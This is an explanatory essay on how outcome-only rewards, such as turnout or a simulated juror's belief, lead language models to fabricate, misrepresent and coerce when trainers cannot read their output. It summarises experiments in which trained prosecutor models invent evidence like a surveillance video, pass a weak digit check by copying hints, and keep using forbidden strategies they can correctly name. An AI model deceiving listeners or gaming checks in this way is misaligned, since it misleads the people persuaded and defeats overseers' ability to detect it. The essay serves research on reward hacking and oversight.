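# Training a model on the effects of its words when the trainer cannot read them

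## The setting: a trainer who sees effects but not meanings

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment (a "token") at a time, drawing each from a learned probability distribution. Developers adjust that distribution through further training, or fine-tuning, usually relying on people to read and judge the model's answers. A developer can instead measure how the text affects its recipients, such as whether they click, donate, vote or change their answer to a survey question, and train the model to produce more of that effect. Nobody has to understand the text for this to work, but a trainer who sees only effects can't tell an honest message from a false or threatening one that works equally well.

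Suppose a campaign wants more Hmong speakers in its district to vote, but nobody on its staff reads Hmong. It has a model write text messages, looks up who voted, and trains the model toward the messages that brought more people to the polls. This example is invented, but it is close to real work. Higher Ground Labs' *Using AI for Multilingual Voter Outreach and Translation* describes a test of AI-translated political messages in six languages, including Hmong, in which 52% preferred the AI-assisted version and 48% the human translation. Higher Ground Labs invests in political technology, so it has a stake in the matter. It still advises campaigns to have a culturally competent staff member or volunteer review the output, which nobody in the invented campaign can do.

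The campaign, which chooses the reward and trains the model, is the *principal*. The model is the *speaker*. The voters are *listeners*, though in other settings a listener may be an animal or another model. A *reader* is anyone who examines the messages' content on the principal's behalf. A voter who reads Hmong is not a reader in this sense, because she doesn't report to the campaign.

### One training step

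The speaker receives a prompt, such as an instruction to write a reminder for voters in a certain precinct, and produces four messages. The campaign sends each one to a randomly chosen group and later looks up the turnout. Suppose the groups vote at 30, 31, 30 and 37 percent. Each message's score is its group's turnout minus the average of 32, so the scores are −2, −1, −2 and +5. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make the fourth message more probable and the other three less so, roughly in proportion to their scores. The cycle then repeats with a new prompt.

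The fourth message might contain the polling station's opening hours, a threat, or an invented fine for people who stay home, and the reward would be calculated the same way. A reward like this, which depends on the effect on listeners and not on the content of the message, is an *outcome-only reward*.

An experiment on real voters suggests which message would win. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, mailed one of four letters to each of about 80,000 households, sent nothing to another 99,999, and measured turnout from public records. Turnout was 29.7% among people who got no letter, 31.5% with an appeal to civic duty, 32.2% with a notice that researchers were studying the recipient's turnout, and 34.5% with a printout of the household's own voting record. It reached 37.8% with the last letter, which also listed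 the neighbors' records and promised to mail everyone an updated chart after the election. Turnout rose with each increase in social pressure. Many recipients of the last letter called the number on it to demand removal from the mailing list, but the turnout figures don't reflect those calls.

A campaign that trained on turnout would probably detect the effect of the neighbors letter sooner than that of the civic-duty letter, provided the speaker produced both. Turnout is a noisy measure, and the larger effect of blunt pressure can be detected with fewer voters. A standard power calculation (80% power, 5% significance, ignoring that people in one household tend to vote together) gives about 10,000 voters per group to distinguish the civic-duty letter from no letter, and a little over 500 for the neighbors letter.

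### Examples, rewards and penalties

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the simplest way to change a model, the developer collects examples of the text it wants and adjusts the weights to make them more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as imitation of preselected examples. Usually a person writes or checks the examples, but the developer can instead select them by their outcomes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a model write two campaign statements for each candidate, showed both to 20 simulated voters, kept the one that the majority preferred and fine-tuned the model on it.

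*Reinforcement learning* trains the model on its own attempts, as in the Hmong example. It scores each message as a whole, and it makes low-scoring messages less likely as well as making high-scoring ones more likely.

Turnout results arrive only once per election, which is far too slow for training that needs thousands of scores. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts a message's outcome, and use its predictions in place of real outcomes during training. The campaign would train one on past messages and their results, often by showing it two messages at a time and training it to score the more effective one higher. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta did this for advertising text, using click rates.

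A principal can also use a reward model without retraining the speaker. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained one on 56,283 political conversations to predict how far a reply would move the other person's opinion. At each turn the speaker drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one to send. On open-weight Llama models this added 2.32 percentage points to the average shift in opinion. Supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. In that study, choosing replies by their predicted effect increased the shift in opinion much more than training the speaker to copy past successes.

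A reward model does not count as a reader, even though it takes the text as input. It outputs a single number, the predicted effect, so a lie that works gets a high number.

A *simulated listener* is a model that plays the voter. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans already use something similar for polling, questioning pools of AI voters supplied by a company called Aaru. A speaker that practices on a simulated listener might learn only that model's quirks. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence against that, since a small model that had practiced on one simulated listener also became more persuasive to listeners built on two other model families. El and Zou showed sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). These results offer the Hmong campaign little reassurance.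 It can't check whether a simulated Hmong voter reacts like a real one, for the same reason that it can't check the messages.

All this optimization moves the speaker away from its starting point, and with enough of it a model may produce odd text that happens to score well. Developers usually put a price on the distance. This is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Adapted slightly from Lambert, the full objective is

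$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the message, π the speaker and *r* the reward. The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is normally a frozen copy of the speaker from before training. The divergence is the average log ratio of the speaker's probability for a message to the reference model's, taken over messages the speaker produces. A larger β keeps the speaker closer to its starting point but limits how much it can change to increase reward.

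If training makes a message 20 times more probable, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so with β at 0.01 the penalty is about 0.03. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used a coefficient of 0.01 in a setting where moving a listener's belief from 10% to 90% gives a reward of 0.8. The comparison is rough because implementations apply the penalty differently, but the penalty looks small next to the reward. With the penalty in place, fabricated claims in the experiment rose from about one per game to more than six.

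A bigger β would slow the change, but the penalty still would not check content, because it depends on the probability the reference model assigns to a message, not on whether the message is true. A fluent, ordinary-looking falsehood may get only a small penalty. And if the reference model writes poor Hmong, the penalty pushes the speaker towards poor Hmong too.

### Four reasons for not reading

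The Hmong campaign doesn't know the language. This is the easiest problem to fix, because the campaign can hire a fluent speaker. Biologists who play calls back to animals and watch the response have nobody to hire. Machine translation helps too, though perhaps less with less common languages like Hmong, where the campaign most needs it. Higher Ground Labs mentions that noÁr, a Hungarian advocacy group, found that AI translated English less well into Hungarian than into more common languages such as Spanish.

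Even a principal who knows the language cannot read everything when there is too much text. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes Convos, a product that sends mass texts in the hope of starting AI conversations with individual voters, who can write back with any question for the rest of the campaign. Each conversation can be different. Hackenburg and colleagues had the same problem in their research, where 91,000 conversations contained 466,769 checkable claims. At five minutes a claim, checking them all would take one person about 39,000 hours, or some 19 years of full-time work. They used a model with web search to check the claims instead.

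During training, the speaker's words can move away from ordinary human use. This is called language drift, and it can make the words incomprehensible even to a fluent reader with unlimited time.

A reader can understand every word of a message and still be unable to judge whether it is true. Knowing Hmong, for example, doesn't tell a reader whether a candidate voted for a bill. Hackenburg and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate a subset of the claims, and the model's accuracy ratings correlated with theirs at 0.84, which is good but still allows many disagreements on individual claims. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a setting that, unlike most real persuasion, has a closed list of facts. Their speaker prosecutes historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and any evidence not on the list for that trial counts as fabricated.

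Reading and measurement can't replace each other, because effects are also hard to judge by reading the text. Earlier research had mixed results when Gerber and colleagues began their experiment, including a finding that telling people not to litter produced more littering than telling them nothing. A careful reader of the neighbors letter could have called it heavy-handed, but she couldn't have known that it would raise turnout by eight points.

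These reasons add up. A campaign may send 50,000 personalized messages, in Hmong, about a local dispute that no translator has heard of.

### "Cannot read" and "does not bother to"

Many principals who don't read their model's messages could do so. Gerber and colleagues paid 30 cents to print and mail each letter, or about $6,000 for each group of 20,000 households, and an afternoon of a translator's time costs a small fraction of that. So if the Hmong campaign sends four fixed messages to everyone, it could read them but has decided not to. If it sends a different message to every voter, or runs open-ended conversations, it is closer to being unable to read them, although it could still read a sample.

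Whether a principal can't read the messages or doesn't try matters for blame and for remedies. A principal who doesn't try needs a reason to start, such as a law or bad publicity, while one who can't read them needs a method. The speaker learns the same thing either way, because its weights change according to the reward, and the reward doesn't depend on why the messages went unread.

### What a reader would add

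Suppose the campaign does find a Hmong speaker. She could report at least four things that the turnout file leaves out.

- Whether the messages are true. In one of El and Zou's election runs, the share of statements that a checking model flagged as disinformation went from 5.70% before training to 6.97% after it. The simulated voters' choices, which were all the speaker trained on, contain no trace of this.
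- What means they use. A reminder, a plea and a threat to tell the neighbors can all produce a vote.
- What else they are likely to do. The campaign counts votes. It doesn't count people who now distrust it, or who block its number and miss the next message about a flood.
- Whom they harm. A text urging everyone in the house to register and vote may raise average turnout and also expose a green-card holder in that house to prosecution, since noncitizens may not vote in federal elections. If that person does vote, the turnout file records a success.

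The trainer can't rely on the listeners to supply this information. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the same model served as both juror and auditor. The speaker's arguments moved it a long way toward conviction when it was the juror and could not see the evidence list. When it was the auditor, with the list and the job of checking, it flagged the inventions in those arguments.

### Where the evidence comes from

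Studies of a principal who truly cannot read are rare. Wei and colleagues come closest on the side of the reward, which is

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where μ<sub>0</sub> is the simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt at the start, μ<sub>3</sub> the belief after three rounds of argument, and *r*<sub>f</sub> a score for putting the output in the right format. Honesty does not enter into it. But the trials are in English and the researchers had a model audit the transcripts, which is how anyone knows about the fabrications. El and Zou also had a model check the messages. Gerber and colleagues wrote theirs.

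Their results are still relevant to a trainer who cannot read the model's output. If researchers read the transcripts but keep what they find out of the reward, the model trains as it would have if nobody could read them, so what it learned is fair evidence about the Hmong campaign's model. But the researchers could then compare versions of the model and add a penalty for fabrication, and a developer who can read may throw out a late version because the text has got worse. The campaign can do none of this, so it may well get worse results than the published ones.

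Most of these experiments use models that write English well, and the listeners are also models. Reasoning alone can't establish how the results would change in other settings. A model with a weak grasp of Hmong might fabricate more simply because it makes more mistakes, or it might persuade so poorly that training has little success to reinforce.

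## Why a reward for effects does not settle what is said

Several messages can have the same effect on a listener, and a reward based only on the outcome doesn't determine which of them a speaker learns to send.

1. The reward depends only on the effect on listeners.
2. Both acceptable and unacceptable messages can produce the effect.
3. Some unacceptable messages produce more of it, or are easier for training to find.
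4. Nobody tells the principal which messages are which.

If all four hold, training favors whichever messages earn the most reward, and the principal can't see whether those messages are acceptable. A message is unacceptable if the principal would reject it after reading it, for example because it contains a lie or a threat. It doesn't follow that the speaker will lie. A speaker rewarded for turnout might send accurate polling hours, but nothing in the training would have ensured it.

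### One effect, many messages

The first premise is true by definition, although a KL penalty complicates matters if the reference model is mostly honest.

The second premise is also easy to accept for most kinds of persuasion. In Michigan, the appeal to civic duty and the threat to show neighbors an updated chart both raised turnout. The premise fails when only acceptable messages work. For example, a text telling people where to vote brings them to the right building only if it gives the correct address.

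Even when honest messages always succeed, the reward doesn't favor them over false ones that also always succeed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers rewards that are 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two or more messages always succeed, a speaker can divide its output among them in infinitely many ways and get the same perfect score. If some of those messages are true and others false, its output could be all true, all false or any mix of the two.

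### Which kind pays more, or is easier to find

The third premise is an empirical claim that won't hold everywhere, but there is a general reason to expect it. Acceptable messages are a subset of all possible messages, so the most effective acceptable message can at best tie with the most effective message overall. A model can also tailor an invented fact to whatever moves the listener, which it can't do with a true one.

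The size of the advantage varies a lot. The neighbors letter beat the civic-duty letter by 6.3 percentage points. In Wei and colleagues' trials, misrepresentation and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger change in belief, but so were logical appeals. In one of their election runs, El and Zou measured a rise in disinformation of only about one percentage point.

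Unacceptable messages can also become more common than acceptable ones without earning more reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) asked a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. An automated check looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning but the correct last two digits, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint. The researchers first trained the model on equal shares of correct answers and copied hints, plus some answers that failed the check. They then rewarded it for passing, with the same reward for correct answers and copied hints. On new prompts, the model passed 99.4% of the time but gave a correct answer 2.2% of the time.

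Moya and colleagues trace this sort of drift to two mechanisms. First, training reinforces whatever the model already does successfully, so errors have more influence on the next update when they make up a larger share of those successes. Second, an update that makes correct answers more likely can make errors more likely still, if the two have enough in common. This could happen in the Hmong campaign, where a true warning about a registration deadline and an invented one use much the same words, so rewarding the first may also make the second more likely.

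The result therefore depends in part on how many of the passing answers are wrong at the start. In a simpler simulation by the same researchers, correctness rose during training when errors began as 10% of the answers that passed, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell throughout when they began as 50%. The reward rose in all three cases.

### What the training record can reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a campaign can't tell from its own data alone, without reading the messages, whether any effective messages are false. The same messages could bring out the same voters in two worlds, one where every effective message is true and another where some are false. The reward doesn't depend on truth, so training runs identically in both worlds and leaves the same record of prompts, messages, scores and model weights. Any alarm the campaign computes from that record will therefore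 go off equally often in both.

A similar argument applies to fixing the problem. Suppose the campaign uses only the record to adjust training, and the adjustment makes some effective false messages rarer. If the true messages had been false and the false ones true, the record would be the same and so would the adjustment, but it would suppress true messages. So no rule based only on the record can guarantee fewer errors without a loss of correct answers.

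The record contains the messages, but the campaign lacks the knowledge to connect their wording to the facts. A reader supplies that knowledge. In the digit task, the researchers took a random quarter of the answers that passed the check, revealed which were correct, and used this information to correct the training. The model then got 95.2% right. However, those labels were always accurate, and a campaign cannot expect the same accuracy from a translator judging a local dispute.

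The proof rules out a guarantee, but outside knowledge may still allow a good guess. For example, a campaign that knows the Michigan results would have reason to be suspicious of a text message that raised turnout by 20 points.

### Whether a KL penalty keeps the speaker honest

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to prevent this kind of problem. They reason that if the reference model rarely lies, a speaker that stays close to it will rarely lie either.

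Suppose the reference model sends an honest reminder 90% of the time and a message about an invented fine 10% of the time. The reminder brings 30% of its recipients to the polls and the false message brings 50%. The best mix for the speaker is the one that maximizes expected turnout minus the penalty. At that mix, moving a little probability from one message to the other can't raise the total, so the quantity *r* − β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) must be the same for both. Solving for π gives

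$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

To compare two outputs, divide one by the other, as *GARDO* (2025) does in a study of reward hacking in diffusion models, a type of model best known for generating images. Here the comparison is

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{false})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})}=\frac{0.10}{0.90}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{0.50-0.30}{\beta}\right)$$

When β is 0.1, the exponential is about 7.4 and the ratio is about 0.82, so 45% of the messages are false. Other values of β give the following results.

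| β | False messages | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 32.0% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 32.8% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 39.0% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 47.2% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 50.0% |

A strong penalty keeps the share of false messages low, but it gives the campaign less than one extra voter per hundred. The campaign can see turnout but not the share of false messages, so if it chooses β by looking at results, it will move down the table toward weaker penalties.

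The example exaggerates the role of lying, because its speaker has only two messages and can improve only by lying, whereas a real speaker could also find better reminders. The 20-point gap is also on the large side. But the same formula still raises the more effective message's share from 10% to about 98% when the gap is 6.3 points, as it was between the Michigan letters, and β is 0.01, the coefficient Wei and colleagues used.

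The penalty fails here because, as Moya and colleagues put it, it limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. It would limit an improvement in honesty as much as a decline.

Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the speaker, penalizes the speaker for dropping messages that the reference model would send, so honest messages disappear more slowly. At a β of 0.01, they would still make up about 4.5% of the total, compared with one in 54 million under the usual penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this version also puts almost all the probability on the strategy with the highest reward once the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

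If the honest and false messages work equally well, the formula leaves the false share at 10% whatever the value of β. But Dymetman argues that real models usually can't represent the mix the formula gives exactly, and that a small β then favors models that concentrate on a few successful outputs. In his toy example with three successful outputs, a model that succeeds 98% of the time and gives the same answer 88% of the time ends up ahead of one that succeeds 93% of the time and nearly preserves the original proportions. If a model concentrates on one message in this way, the reward does not determine whether that message is true.

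*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment close to the setting of a speaker and a simulated listener. The speaker played a teacher, and its reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies, as scored by another model. The speaker's divergence from the reference model over a whole conversation couldn't exceed a fixed budget. With a budget of 20 nats (the unit of divergence under natural logarithms), the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Empty turns were also short, so more of them fit in a conversation. A judging model preferred the untrained teacher in 88.7% of comparisons.

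Almost all of the divergence came at the beginning. Once a conversation contains a few silent turns, the reference model itself predicts more silence, so continuing adds hardly any divergence. A limit of 10 nats is enough to let the speaker always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations. Raising the false message from 10% to 100% takes only 2.3 nats.

Cohen and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for such openings. A model that imitates people is uncertain about what they would never do, so it must give some probability to many such actions, especially simple ones. A trained model can therefore stay close to the imitator and still do things the people would never do. Their proof concerns an idealized, uncomputable imitator, and the silent teacher supports only part of it, but it is a good reason not to treat the reference model as a stand-in for an honest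 campaign worker.

In practice the penalty may be weaker than this suggests, or absent. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen target, in effect deciding in advance how much change to allow. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent language models, including GLM-4.5, omit the penalty.

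### Whether listeners can protect themselves

Voters who expect a campaign to exaggerate will discount what it tells them, and lying may no longer help the campaign. Economists have worked out how much this can protect voters in the best case.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so with no further information she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor reveals everything, the judge convicts the guilty 30%.

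The prosecutor can do better by designing a less precise investigation. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. He picks tests that point to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and that clear the other 40. He reports every result truthfully, and the judge knows how the tests work. When she hears that a test points to guilt, she knows that this happens for 60 defendants, half of them guilty. The probability of guilt is exactly 50%, so she convicts, and the prosecutor gets 60 convictions out of 100.

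The judge is no worse off by her own standard, because she is right 70 times out of 100, just as she would have been if she had acquitted everyone. But her 30 mistakes now put innocent people in prison instead of letting guilty people go free. A reader who checked each of the prosecutor's statements would have found nothing false, so fact-checking alone doesn't make persuasion harmless.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that this is the most the prosecutor can get from any form of communication with the same rational judge. The judge's beliefs must average out to what she believed at the start. She puts the probability of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in 40, which averages to 30%.

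This protection depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor chooses his tests, and on his having to report what they find. Suppose neither condition holds, and he announces that the tests point to guilt for all 100 defendants. If the judge still believes he is running the original investigation, she convicts all 100. If she knows he always makes the same announcement, she ignores it and convicts nobody. His words are the same in both cases, so her protection comes entirely from knowing how he produces them.

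Courts and journals can sometimes enforce the conditions. The US Supreme Court's *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favors the defendant, and major medical journals accept a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A Hmong voter who receives a text message has no such rule to rely on. The habits of the model that wrote it change with every training step, and even the campaign doesn't know what they are.

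In most language-model experiments, the listener also doesn't know the speaker's rule for choosing messages. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* presents its method as persuasion through selective disclosure without deception, and its theory starts with a speaker that publicly commits to such a rule. In its training setup, though, the listener sees only the message, and the speaker doesn't have to follow a rule. In Wei and colleagues' trials, the prompt told the juror to follow Bayes' rule, yet after training, the speaker, acting as prosecutor, raised the juror's belief in guilt from 10% to an average of 96%. If 10% of defendants had actually been guilty, a Bayesian juror who knew how the prosecutor chose its messages would have ended at 10% on average.

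Wary listeners help a little even without this knowledge. When they catch a lie, it stops earning reward, so training discourages it. But training still favors whatever they don't catch, which may be a more convincing lie.

### Paying for one task out of several

Employers have a related problem because much of what they want from workers is hard to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks and an employer who pays according to measured results. If the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others. The case for paying by results on any task therefore gets weaker as competing tasks get harder to measure, and a fixed wage can be the best contract even when one task is easy to measure.

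Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own rating. Factory workers paid by the piece may likewise produce more at lower quality or wear out the machines.

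The campaign is in the employer's position, with turnout as the measured task and honesty as an unmeasured one. The comparison isn't exact, because a teacher has limited hours and time spent on test preparation always leaves less for something else. A language model needs no more effort to write a true sentence than a false one, so its honesty suffers only where honesty loses votes or where training happens to find the false message first. But a teacher on a fixed wage may still care about curiosity. The closest equivalent for a speaker is to leave it untrained on turnout, which preserves whatever honesty the reference model had and gives up the extra votes.

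Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer who can't measure a task can restrict the activities that compete with it. They predict that firms will limit personal business at work most strictly for employees whose performance is hard to measure. A campaign could similarly restrict what the speaker sends.

### When rewarding effects alone is safe

An outcome-only reward is safe when one of the premises fails and the principal has good reason to believe that it does.

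The simplest way to achieve this is to restrict the speaker to messages that someone has already read. If a translator approves 20 reminders and training only chooses which voter gets which one, the speaker can't invent a fine. This works better than a KL penalty because a forbidden message has a probability of exactly zero, which no reward can raise, whereas an unrestricted language model gives almost every message at least a tiny probability. The campaign loses any new wording the speaker might have discovered, and it still needs to consider whether an approved message could harm some recipients.

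The reward is also fairly safe when the effect depends on the message being true. Directions to a polling station are the clearest case, and technical instructions are similar if the reward depends on whether the repaired machine runs. Here the KL formula works in the campaign's favor. If the honest message succeeds 50% of the time and the false one 30%, a β of 0.05 cuts the share of false messages from 10% to 0.2%. But the falsehood has to fail before the principal measures the result, because a lie that voters discover the day after the election will already have been rewarded.

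A very short or heavily penalized training run is safe in a more limited sense, because it leaves the speaker about as honest as it was before. But the campaign would need someone who can read the speaker's words to judge how honest it was originally, and the trained speaker would persuade hardly any better than the original.

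## False claims and pressure when persuasion is rewarded

In most experiments so far, models made false claims more often after training rewarded them for persuading. The increase ranged from a fraction of a percentage point to roughly sixfold, and in some runs false claims became less frequent.

### Sorting the messages

Persuasion, in the broad sense used here, is any attempt to change what people believe or do by sending them messages. Some writers reserve the word for honest attempts. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which deceives them instead. An outcome-only reward pays for both, so the means need separate names. Take four texts that the Hmong campaign's speaker might send:

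- "The polls at the library close at 8 p.m." If that is the right time, this is honest persuasion.
- "The county fines people who don't vote." This is a fabrication, a specific claim with no basis in the facts the speaker has.
- "The mayor voted to close the clinic," when the mayor voted to move it across the street. This is misrepresentation, which distorts a real fact.
- "We'll tell your neighbors if you stay home." This is coercion, which puts pressure on the listener in place of a reason. It may be perfectly true.

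Deception depends on the speaker as well as the text. A person who invents the fine, knowing there isn't one, is lying. A model might produce the same sentence because it can't tell the invented fine from a real one, which is usually called hallucination. Both mislead the voter, but researchers try to tell them apart by asking the model, outside the conversation, whether the claim is true. A speaker can also deceive without saying anything false, by leaving things out or hiding its purpose.

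### A prosecutor trained on a juror's belief

Wei and colleagues built their courtroom from 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The speaker acts as prosecutor and sees a list of evidence for each trial, which is hidden from the juror. The researchers trained on 1,121 trials and kept 100 for testing. In each of three rounds, the speaker writes an argument of about 500 words and the juror replies with a probability of guilt. The reward depends almost entirely on how far that probability rises.

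The main speakers were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open-weight models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. A neutral juror started at 50%, and a stubborn one at 10% with instructions to demand decisive proof and discount rhetoric. The prosecutor had instructions to be honest about what it presented but received no reward for honesty.

Over 100 training steps, the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B speaker and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B speaker, out of a possible 0.90. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Speakers trained against the stubborn juror fabricated something in nearly all trials, compared with 73% for those trained against the neutral juror. A juror that requires decisive proof probably rewards invented proof more, because the real evidence in an old theft case is seldom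 decisive.

In one such case, two men stood accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4B speaker told the juror about a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house, neither of which was on the evidence list. The trials end in 1913, decades before surveillance video existed. The speaker also said that only one of the defendants could get into the room where the bag was found, although a constable had testified that the key was on the outside of the door. It told the juror that the evidence "now strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%".

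The study classifies that last sentence as coercion, in the category of dictating the juror's belief. Real prosecutors routinely say similar things, so the coercion figures mix mild cases with serious ones such as impersonating the court. The study sorts persuasion into 42 strategies, 11 of them forbidden. The 31 acceptable ones include time pressure and appeals to guilt, fear and the listener's existing beliefs, and a principal might well object to some of these too.

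Training on trials also made the speakers fabricate more on tasks they had not been trained on. The researchers tested them as a seller inviting a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a tired patient. Fabrications rose substantially in both, and for the 8B speaker they more than doubled. A campaign that trained a speaker on turnout and then used it to answer questions about, say, health clinics might therefore get more fabrications in those answers too.

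Wei and colleagues told the juror that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it revealed was always true. This probably affects the numbers, because a juror with that assurance has little reason to doubt a surveillance video. Hmong voters get no such promise about a text message, so fabrication may be less effective with them.

The other feature is that one model serves as both juror and auditor. An argument that confuses it as juror might still confuse it as auditor, even when it has the evidence list. Doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 transcripts and agreed with 95% of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which corrects for agreement by chance), but they saw the verdicts first, which tends to raise agreement. The transcripts also came only from untrained speakers and speakers trained with a penalty, not from the outcome-only runs that produced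 the figure of six fabrications. I still expect a large increase because the inventions are so crude, but the exact count depends on one model's judgment.

### Which strategies paid

To find out what the juror responded to, the researchers collected 8,800 transcripts and had the auditor mark which of the 42 strategies appeared in each. They then measured how strongly the use of each strategy correlated with a higher final belief in guilt. Because some trials have stronger evidence and some prompts and speakers are more persuasive in general, they first subtracted the average effect of each trial and each setup.

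The strategies most strongly associated with a larger shift included misrepresentation, false information, logical appeals, telling the juror what to believe, and anchoring, which means offering an early reference point for later judgments. Honest argument therefore worked too, and training could in principle have increased only that.

These are correlations. A confident, detailed argument may contain more inventions and also more of whatever moved the juror, and adjusting for trial and setup wouldn't separate the two. The correlations also don't explain why training increased the use of forbidden strategies as much as it did. One reason may be that a fabricated confession is easy to produce in any trial, while a good logical argument has to fit the evidence in that case.

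### Lying or failing to notice

If a speaker can recognize its own inventions, a principal might get somewhere by asking it about them. If it can't, asking won't help.

Wei and colleagues took 100 fabricated claims from each speaker at the start, middle and end of training, then asked the speaker at each of those stages whether the claims were true. In one version of the test, the speaker got the case, the evidence and the claim, and didn't have to persuade anyone. In the other, they replayed the trial until just before the fabrication and had the judge interrupt with the question, which the speaker had to answer truthfully for the record. One claim came from the 1804 trial of Francis Smith, accused of murdering Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The speaker had said that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

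Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize, which fits the surveillance video. But speakers from later in training were worse at recognizing any given set of fabrications. These speakers also made more mistakes during a trial than outside it. The researchers conclude that some fabrications are deception and others are hallucination.

When a speaker says in mid-trial that a claim it invented is true, the test can't cleanly distinguish whether it failed to notice the problem or was still acting as prosecutor. A correct answer afterwards also doesn't establish that the speaker had classified the claim as false when it wrote it. Either way, the result is discouraging for a principal who wants to question the speaker, because the answers became less reliable as training went on.

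Another experiment bears more directly on the cause. The researchers added a second training objective, which rewarded the speaker for correctly labeling statements as true or false. The statements were real evidence, paraphrases of it, real evidence with one detail changed, and the speakers' own inventions. The researchers included the paraphrases and altered items to keep the speaker from judging by length, since the inventions averaged about 10 words and the real evidence about 33. The speaker became nearly perfect at detecting false statements, but the number of forbidden strategies per trial hardly changed.

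So failing to notice the forbidden strategies can't be the main reason speakers used them, at least in these models. A speaker that could correctly label an invented claim when asked still persuaded in much the same way, because it was still rewarded for doing so.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to state the rules in the speaker's prompt. Wei and colleagues defined all 42 strategies there and forbade the 11 bad ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this cut the number of forbidden strategies per trial by 6.2% for the 4B speaker and 13.8% for the 8B speaker.

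They then added supervised fine-tuning on 614 transcripts in which the auditor had found nothing forbidden. The reductions were 19.2% and 27.2% when the speaker's own base model had written the transcripts, and 45.1% and 16.4% when OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had written them.

Most of this improvement disappeared when the researchers trained for belief shift again, although the speakers that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat cleaner. In some transcripts, the speaker correctly listed the forbidden strategies in the reasoning it wrote before its argument, then used them in the argument anyway.

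Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for every forbidden strategy that the auditor found:

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f-0.3\sum_k x_k$$

Here *x<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if strategy *k* appears anywhere in the speaker's arguments for that trial and 0 otherwise. The stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so using three forbidden strategies cancels out even the largest possible gain.

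After 200 steps, the penalty had reduced forbidden strategies by 56.7% for the 4B speaker and 55.3% for the 8B speaker. It also limited the gains in persuasion, with belief shift improving by 27.3% and 26.0% over training, compared with about 76% and 132% in the outcome-only runs. This comparison is rough because the penalized speakers started with the longer prompt. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's clean transcripts improved both results, reducing forbidden strategies by 72.1% and 60.5% and increasing belief shift by 31.0% and 48.5%. These small models then had about the same trade-off between persuasion and misconduct as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The pattern was similar when a DeepSeek model played the juror.

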